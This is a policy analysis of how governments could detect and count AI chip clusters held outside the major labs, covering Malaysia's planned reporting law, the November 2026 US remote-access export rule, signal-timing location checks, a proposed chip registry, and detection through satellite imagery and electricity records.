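Malaysia is the only one of these countries planning to make data centres report chips directly. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said applicants would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many GPUs they are bringing into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). They would also report electricity use. The government wants to stop re-exports of restricted chips and is responding partly to new US export rules.

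Malaysia's government plans to keep monitoring data centres after it approves them, but has not announced a minimum size. By mid-November it had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口*.

The plan became narrower within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reported Johari's statement that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. A Malaysian university that built a cluster from uncontrolled chips, such as older or weaker models, might not have to declare any. This limit is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but a regulator measuring computing power would need to count the other chips too, since enough weak chips can match a smaller number of strong ones.

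The ministry also admitted that it did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Tan added that colocation operators may not know who ultimately uses the computers in their buildings. If so, requiring operators to report their customers would tell the ministry who rents the space, but those tenants may be renting the computers to someone else.

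Johari has shown less interest in companies that use chips themselves. Asked about Speedmatrix, a firm accused of helping Chinese users obtain Nvidia chips, the minister said no law seemed relevant if the company had bought the GPUs for its own data centres. Under that approach, an outside holder would report how many chips it was importing and would then probably hear little more from the government.

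Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without chip models, a count of 1,000 GPUs could mean 1,000 or 2,500 H100-equivalents. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, though The Jakarta Post's version of the same report adds that this depends on government approval.

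### A 2-megawatt university machine room

A university machine room with an IT load of 2 megawatts, filled with H100 servers, could power about 1,570 chips at Nvidia's maximum rating. Storage and networking equipment would reduce that number, but servers often draw less than their maximum, and managers who rely on this could fit in nearly 2,000. A range of 1,500–2,000 H100-equivalents seems reasonable.

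A cluster of that size could train a substantial model. At 40% of its rated speed, it could repeat the Apertus training run of 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in about three to four and a half months, and reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in five to six and a half months.

The table applies each rule as if the same room were in that country or state.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Size trigger | H100s at the trigger | What the authority would learn about the room |
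|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | In force | 500 kW IT load | 400 | Owner, operator, municipality, power capacity, energy and water use |
| UK bill, if the room also serves others | Final parliamentary stages | 1 MW IT load | 800 | Operator's name, address and directors |
| UK bill, if it serves only the university | Final parliamentary stages | 10 MW IT load | 8,000 | Nothing |
| Singapore's efficiency licence | Passed in October 2026 | 3 MW IT load | 2,400 | Nothing |
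| US bill S.5054 | Introduced in July 2026 | 25 MW total demand | 18,000 | Nothing |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | 75 MW connection | 54,000 | Nothing |
| Malaysia's planned law | Bill expected in 2027 | None announced | Unknown | Operator, location, electricity use and number of US-controlled chips, if universities are covered |

Only the EU scheme would definitely require a report on this 2-megawatt room, and the report would not show that the room contained AI chips. Two megawatts could power about 2,500 older A100s, equivalent to 800 H100s, or about 1,100 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 2,750 H100s. It could also power ordinary processors running climate simulations. China's LineShine draws 42 megawatts and has no AI chips, but an analyst who knew only its power draw might have guessed that it was a cluster of 30,000 H100s.

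Monthly electricity figures would help only a little. A room that draws 2 megawatts at full load uses 1,440 megawatt-hours in 30 days, so a total close to that would show that the computers were busy. It would not distinguish a long training run from a well-run queue of scientific jobs, because both produce steady demand. Tom's Hardware concludes that counting chips reliably would need physical inventories or some way of tracking individual chips.

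Power figures are better at setting an upper limit on computing. If Blackwells were the most efficient chips on the market, a regulator could assume that the room contained only those and calculate that the room would need at least 15 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% of rated speed. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take almost three years. A regulator concerned only with runs of that size could reasonably ignore the room without knowing what was in it, but one concerned with models like Apertus would have to ask the university.

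## What chip sales, export licences and location checks reveal

The companies that make, sell and deliver AI chips know far more about what a data centre contains than anyone could work out from its electricity use. They keep records of orders, deliveries and repairs, but most of these are private, and each company usually knows only its own suppliers and customers. US export law gives the government some of this information when chips go abroad, but almost none about chips that a university or trading firm buys and uses inside the United States.

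### From the factory to the data centre

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A factory makes the chip to Nvidia's design, and a packaging plant joins it to its memory. Nvidia sells it to a server maker, which typically puts eight in one machine and sells the machine to the final buyer or a reseller. The final buyer installs the machine in its own building or in rented space.

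| Company | What it normally knows | What the US government can see |
|---|---|---|
| Factory or packager | Who designed the chip and how many it made | Licence applications for some designers' chips |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Which server makers bought the chips | Licence applications for some exports |
| Server maker or reseller | The next buyer and the delivery address | Licence applications or monthly reports for some exports |
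| Final buyer | How many chips it has, where they are and what they do | Nothing routinely, unless it resells or moves them under a licence |
| Owner of a rented building | The customer's name and power use | Nothing routinely about the chips |

The rules for chip factories mainly concern who designs a chip, and they do not identify universities that buy finished servers. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, added checks on factories and packagers in January 2025. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways they can show that an advanced chip is not a controlled data-centre chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

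Sales records often identify only the first buyer. A US university that replaces 1,000 H100s can sell the old ones to a broker without telling Nvidia or the government. Nvidia might learn about the new owner if that owner asks for repairs or support.

Sales records may not show who uses leased chips. If a finance company buys 10,000 chips and leases them to a trading firm, the record may name only the finance company. Loans can be easier to trace, because a US lender that takes chips as security usually files a public notice naming the borrower. But the notice may describe the security only as "all equipment", without giving the number of chips.

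Hosting can also hide who uses the chips. A delivery record may give the address of a colocation building where dozens of customers keep their servers, and the building's owner may never count the chips in each customer's racks.

Sales records can be wrong even about which country the chips are in. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. He added that the government tracks the chips that stay and knows exactly how data centres there use them. If so, the government may already know about large clusters held by Singapore's universities and firms.

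### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting the computing power of chips they cannot buy. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The document is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while the bureau was still collecting comments.

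BIS used to treat this kind of rental as outside its authority. It said in a 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

#### The licence trigger

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country.

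National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts one H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the trigger works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to a restricted company without passing the threshold. The limit is 333 for the B200, which scores 36,000.

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company is below the threshold, while a site with only 800 is above it if it rents them all to that company.

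BIS adds up computing power across data centres that are linked closely enough to share work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves unclear whether to combine the computing power provided to separate restricted companies. If a data centre operator rented 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it could argue that both were below the threshold, while BIS could count all 1,000 together.

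The threshold still allows substantial training. At 40% of their rated speed, 757 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take them about four months.

#### Checking customers

Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

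That presumption gives a secretive buyer a reason to answer, because the supplier may otherwise not deliver. But the questions are about restricted customers. A trading firm in London could say it has no customers, and the supplier would not need to ask what AI models the firm trains.

If a foreign data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips don't move. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this, according to Jones Day. BIS would probably learn of such a change only if the data centre applied for a licence or someone else reported it.

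Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at that scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications could give BIS its first official information about some of these arrangements.

#### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. This requirement applies regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold or whether Chinese customers are involved, so a supplier could need a licence to provide controlled chips to a Malaysian university for its own research.

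Resales inside these countries also become more visible to BIS. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* explains that a Singapore company must now get a US licence before selling affected products to another local company. BIS doesn't routinely receive notice of such sales in most other countries.

The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, but only if BIS receives monthly reports on their purchases. The exporter, not the buyer, files these reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

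This is close to an entry in a chip registry, but the required details do not include serial numbers, so BIS could not tell from the reports alone whether a chip in a later sale was one it had already counted.

### What the rule reveals about outside holders

Suppose a trading firm buys 10,000 H100s for its own use. What BIS learns depends mostly on where the firm puts them.

| Location and headquarters | What BIS routinely receives |
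|---|---|
| Singapore, with headquarters there | A licence application from the supplier |
| Singapore, with a US parent company | A monthly report with the buyer, parent, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date |
| London, with headquarters there | Nothing, although the supplier must keep its customer checks |
| Texas, with headquarters there | Nothing |

For the firm in Singapore, BIS would learn that a large cluster probably exists, which country it is in, how large it is and who bought it, but less about how it is used. The information covers new purchases, so BIS would have to add up several shipments to estimate a cluster's size, and would miss chips that arrived before the rule.

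BIS collects this information to enforce US trade policy. An AI regulator in Singapore or Brazil would have to ask the US government for it or create its own reporting requirement, as Malaysia plans to do.

The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it reveals very little about clusters in the United States. National Law Review notes that it does not cover even a US data centre that rents computing power to a Chinese company. It therefore does not cover a Texas trading firm that uses its cluster only for its own work.

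Other trade records might help a little. Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so US customs has import records for many of the servers or parts. But the importer may be a server maker or distributor rather than the cluster's owner, and a customs category for computers does not separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

A separate BIS rule of January 2026 caps sales of some chips to China at a share of the same product's US sales. Applying the cap requires a total for US shipments, which could improve estimates of US computing power, but it does not require a list of the universities and trading firms that bought the chips.

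### Megaspeed and the reliability of paper records

Most of the records described so far depend on what a buyer tells a seller. The seller repeats the buyer's name, address and intended use in a licence application or monthly report. If the buyer's statement is false, every later document may match it and still be wrong.

According to HeadTopics, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies in February 2025. They investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over potential offences including false declarations about server purchases. In June 2025 US authorities verified a shipment after delivery in an on-site check of the company, with Singapore's cooperation.

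Megaspeed remained under suspicion after the check. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* says a Singapore company, evidently Megaspeed, had been under investigation for violating US export controls.

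These are allegations, and none of these accounts reports a finding that Megaspeed made a false declaration or sent chips to a prohibited destination. The case is therefore weak evidence that sales records are often false, and it does not show how often outside holders lie about their purchases.

Officials do not seem to regard paper records as enough when they have doubts. Singapore opened a criminal investigation, and US authorities wanted to see the hardware. Site visits also have limits, because finding 1,000 chips in a building in June does not establish that they were still there in July, whereas a remote check could be repeated every day.

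### Using signal times to check a chip's location

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip answered.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The server can therefore calculate the greatest possible distance to the chip:

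maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds. The chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok.

A second server can narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip in 1 millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of that city, which rules out Singapore, Jakarta and Bangkok.

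The real distance is usually much shorter than the maximum. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delays. An extra 5 milliseconds of delay increases the maximum distance by 750 kilometres. A slow answer doesn't show that a chip is far away, because the owner may just have a poor connection.

Location checks based on network round-trip time are good at ruling out distant countries but too imprecise to find a particular building. Singapore would be hard to distinguish from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, because a distance of 25 kilometres changes the round-trip time by less than 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could easily hide.

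The location check also works only if the chip can respond. Some defence agencies and trading firms may keep their clusters off the internet for good security reasons. A regulator could let them run the check through a trusted server inside the building or accept inspections instead, but it should not treat a missing response as proof that the chips have moved.

A timed signal does not identify a chip's owner or show what the chip is computing. But if a record linked each chip's key to an owner, a regulator could use the signals to check, without visiting a university, whether its 10,000 chips were all still in the right country.

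### The Chip Security Act and manufacturers' tools

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks or similar measures for exported chips. According to Eastland, the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

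The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If the act passed this month with that deadline unchanged, the department could take until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

The mechanism could use facility inspections or company attestations instead of timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These methods would produce very different evidence, since a timed signal comes from the chip itself and an attestation is another statement from the company.

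Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can prepare. The criticism is reasonable, but the Commerce Department could presumably require unannounced visits when it writes the detailed rules.

A larger limitation for oversight of outside holders is that the March text covers only chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip that goes directly to a US university would be exempt, and one already installed abroad would seem to be covered only if someone transferred it again. The purpose is to detect illegal diversion to "destinations of concern". A mechanism could do that by showing that a chip was somewhere outside China, but a British regulator would want to know which British firm had it.

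Chip companies' public and private statements about whether the technology is ready appear to conflict. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could implement the requirements. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to a request for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account.

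Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could use signal delays to estimate which country a chip was in. The software may help owners keep track of their own chips or reassure a supplier, but it does little to find owners who want to stay unknown, because they can decline to install it.

### Registering every chip

Yonadav Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential plan for verifying rules on large training runs. Under the plan, chips would occasionally save snapshots of the models they were training, and inspectors could later compare these with the developer's records. The directory was meant to stop anyone from evading these checks by building a large cluster from chips the inspectors didn't know about.

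Unlike a duty to declare clusters, a chip registry can give the regulator the first buyer's name even if the buyer never comes forward, because the manufacturer or server maker can make the first entry. For example, a trading firm that bought 10,000 chips from one supplier would appear in the registry as soon as the supplier filed its sales.

The entry would need a serial number, the owner, the location and perhaps a separate name for the user. Without the user's name, a regulator asking about leased chips could contact the finance company that owns them instead of the organisation using them.

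#### Resale and scrapping

A registry could handle resale much as many countries handle the resale of cars. The seller would report the new owner, the new owner would confirm the purchase, and the seller would stay responsible for the chips until both had done so. This would give the seller a strong reason to file. The paperwork would add work to small sales, so a government might exempt buyers with only a few chips, but it would then need a way to notice when a buyer's small purchases added up to a large cluster.

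Scrapping is harder to confirm. An owner could report 1,000 chips as destroyed and keep using them. A registry could require a certificate from an approved recycler, who would record the serial numbers before destroying the chips. Manufacturers could do the same for faulty chips that customers return under warranty.

Inspectors would not have to count every chip to check the remaining entries. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips at a site but 5% are missing. If an inspector picks 59 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

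1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

If 1% of registered chips are missing, an inspector would need to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. These checks would not detect unregistered chips held elsewhere.

#### Chips already in use

Starting with new sales would be simpler than tracing millions of existing chips. It would also cover most computing power fairly quickly if sales kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently.

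If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, a registry of all new chip sales would cover about 60% of the computing power ever sold by the end of its first year and 84% by the end of its second. If last year's sales are 1 unit, all earlier sales add up to about 0.67 units, so the unregistered stock is 1.67 units. The registry would gain 2.5 units in its first year and 6.25 in its second.

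A university that bought its cluster before the registry began could run it for years without being registered, which the average does not show. Finding such clusters would still require a declaration from the owner or a search of old sales records. If growth slowed, older chips would also make up a larger share of the total.

A national registry would miss chips whose makers or sellers did not report to it. The United States has considerable influence over Nvidia and AMD, but a registry based on US law would be much less likely to cover chips that Chinese companies design and sell in China.

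#### Who pays and what could leak

A small fee on the first sale could pay for much of the work. A $10 fee would add 0.03% to the price of an H100-equivalent, which is about $31,000. Inspections would cost more per site, and a government might prefer to fund them from taxes so that universities did not have to pay. Companies would also have to pay for matching serial numbers to customers and correcting mistakes.

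Leaks are a more serious objection than cost. If the registry leaked, competitors could learn how quickly a trading firm was expanding, thieves could find buildings containing hundreds of millions of dollars of chips, and a hostile government could identify clusters used for defence. The risk grows if one database holds every owner's address.

The regulator could reduce the risk of revealing clusters' locations by keeping the registry confidential and storing addresses separately from owners' names. It could also let sensitive owners file a sealed entry, using a cryptographic method that prevents them from changing the details later. The regulator would open the entry only during an inspection. This would protect the location of a military cluster quite well, but until the regulator opened the entry, it would know little more than that an owner had filed something.

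## What satellite images and electricity records can detect

Sales records and chip registries depend on what buyers and sellers report, but a regulator can also examine a site through satellite images and the electricity company's records. This works well for the largest AI data centres, most of which have already been in the news. It becomes unreliable for clusters of about 10,000 H100s, the size of the trading firm's, and is unlikely to reveal a university machine room.

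### Recognising a data centre from above

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of which is usually outdoors. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, because this combination distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories.

Cooling units usually look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like narrower boxes without fans and stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered with metal frames and cables, but in China it is often hidden inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two large sites, adds that operators in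 hot countries may also keep substations indoors. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Most of these features are visible in images with 50-centimetre pixels, though counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which is enough to see cleared land and new buildings. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Checking one suspicious address is therefore cheap, but a single set of images covering Germany would cost over $5 million at the lowest price.

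Analysts check what they see in satellite images against permits. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the owner's name, the address and each generator's capacity. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power. At some sites, including many of the largest, it is much lower, so Epoch AI compares it with other evidence.

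### From a building to a chip count

Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or a social media post. For example, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County. They found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that they recognised from their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The researchers sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites during a search for a Meta data centre in Ohio.

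The next step is to identify and count the cooling units. Epoch AI has a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The power available to the computers follows from that:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The whole site's peak power is its IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others.

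One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule.

The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

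An H100 draws up to 1,275 watts including server overhead, which is its share of the power used by the server's other parts. Epoch AI multiplies this by an IT overhead of 1.14 to cover computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts. A site with 14.5 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 10,000 H100s.

#### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true capacity, and between 77% and 118% of a reference value in others. However, it had adjusted the model to fit some of these reference values, so the agreement is weaker evidence of how accurate the model would be on a new site. Epoch AI expects 80% of its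 IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's researchers took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, and first calculated its capacity as 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of its size.

The type of chip is a further source of error, and probably a worse one for outside holders. For large companies, Epoch AI infers the type from its data on chip purchases. It assumes, for instance, that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s. It has no comparable data for most trading firms or universities. If an analyst estimates a trading firm's IT power at 14.5 megawatts and the firm uses H100s, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 7,100 to 14,000 chips. If the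 firm might use the more efficient Blackwells instead, the upper end rises to about 24,500 H100-equivalents.

Known sites differ by a similar amount. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI. A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 480, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 2026).

#### Telling whether a site is running

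The Horinger entry shows what repeated satellite images can establish in a country where outsiders have few documents. The researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because the image showed coloured smears on its cooling fans. Satellites often record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades appear smeared. In March 2026 the researchers saw water vapour above some of that building's towers but none above a newer building, which still had a crane over it. By May the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI estimates that the whole site had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August.

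### Following known sites and finding new ones

Epoch AI launched its catalogue in 2025 with 13 US sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which held 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now covers 99 sites with an estimated 46%, although the Epoch AI researchers give a range of 30% to 79% for that share.

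This growth mostly reflects how well the researchers can document sites that someone has already mentioned. The 99 sites average about 159 megawatts of IT power, 11 times what the trading firm needs. Epoch AI mostly prioritises the biggest sites and acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. It also expects to miss some sites too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

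The Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar view from its two cases. In October 2024, the data-centre company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed ground, consistent with Khazna's statement that work had begun. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame seems to have been only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a regulator relying on its press releases would have had the wrong completion date for the frame.

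The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about as big as the larger one, so the study estimated its capacity at 150 megawatts too, and a later statement from the utility supported this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although permits were available for only 15. After complaints from residents, xAI began removing the extra ones.

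In both cases the author knew where to look. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown data centres, since even very large ones can look like generic industrial buildings. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings. The author had worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the study is better read as a guide to the method than as an independent test of it.

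### Clymer's test of an image classifier

If software could recognise data centres in satellite images, a regulator would not need a lead for each one. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested such a program against a set of known data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

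The program missed all four small data centres in the test, which is fairly good evidence that it finds fewer than half of such sites but weak evidence that it finds none. A program that could find half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's performance could drop anywhere in that range. The trading firm's cluster would be in that range if the firm used Blackwells, which would need about 7 megawatts.

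Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites were in the test, so the perfect score is hard to judge. If there were 20, a program that missed one in ten on average would still have had a 12% chance of finding them all.

They also leave out the number of false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a real search. If a regulator ran the program on images of a million buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 false leads to check, possibly more than the number of data centres above 10 megawatts in the world.

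Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis. They add that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones.

### Why smaller clusters are harder to see

The physical reasons for the limit are more convincing than the test. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes, assuming roughly 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table uses their figures, except for the largest site's power, which comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

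| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How common similar equipment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large outdoor installation | Mostly at other large industrial sites |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Cooling towers on 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Central chillers at 3% of US commercial buildings |
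| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Packaged units at 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers are worth the expense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, compared with 43% of the largest US commercial buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard a row of towers beside a small building as a strong clue that it houses a computing cluster.

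A cluster a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers, as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets do. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks the same from outside as that of an ordinary shop or office.

The building statistics suggest a less sharp line between 10,000 and 1,000. Cooling towers on smaller buildings and central chillers are about equally rare, at 3% each. The United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, so each type of equipment would give roughly 175,000 candidates. The larger cluster stands out because of the size of its equipment. Its towers stand in tall groups on the ground, whereas an office block might have a small unit on the roof. An analyst can fairly easily see this difference at a single building, but detecting it automatically across a whole country would be much harder.

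Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images and can show a building from the side, which may help detect clusters of around 1,000 chips, but they still show only the exterior. Koopmanschap and Barten are writing about international agreements, where a government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over its territory. A regulator working in its own country would rarely have that problem.

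What a satellite can detect depends on heat, so more computing power can go undetected as chips improve, just as more can fit under a legal threshold set in megawatts. Ten megawatts can run Blackwells equivalent to about 13,750 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips deliver 1.6 times as much computing power per watt each year. If that continues for two years, 10 megawatts could run the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster could reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks, and it would be no easier to see than a less powerful 10-megawatt cluster is today.

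All these figures are for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

### What electricity records add

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses and often know when. Most commercial buildings use much more during the day than at night. A data centre's use is high and nearly constant, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching utility records for large, flat loads. The electricity companies would have to cooperate, which a national regulator could probably require by law.

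Many other customers have flat loads too. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run day and night, and large hospitals and university campuses use a lot of power at all hours. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI clusters because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, about five times what the trading firm's site needs.

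Counts of data centres give a rough idea of how many sites a regulator would still have to check after ruling out other kinds of facility. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They thought the first range was probably too low because it omitted Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. The second omission matters here because many holders outside the licensed developers would run their own data centres.

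Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 facilities draw more than 1 megawatt, although the estimates they use strictly support a lower limit of 335. Either range is too wide to plan a search around. At 0.1 megawatts, a cluster's load resembles that of a medium-sized business with large refrigerators, and the United States has millions of such customers.

Average electricity consumption can also understate a site's capacity. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their maximum power because of maintenance and idle time. The trading firm's 14-megawatt site might therefore average about 10 megawatts. An analyst who mistook that average for the maximum would estimate 7,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

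Combining images with electricity records should help. The records may show unusually high electricity use in a building that looks ordinary, and images may show that a steady load comes from a paper mill. The two kinds of evidence seem somewhat less independent than Koopmanschap and Barten assume, because a hospital has both large chillers and a high load at night, so it could be mistaken for a computing cluster in both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that images will be most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites, and the same is probably true of electricity records.

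### Owners, users and workloads

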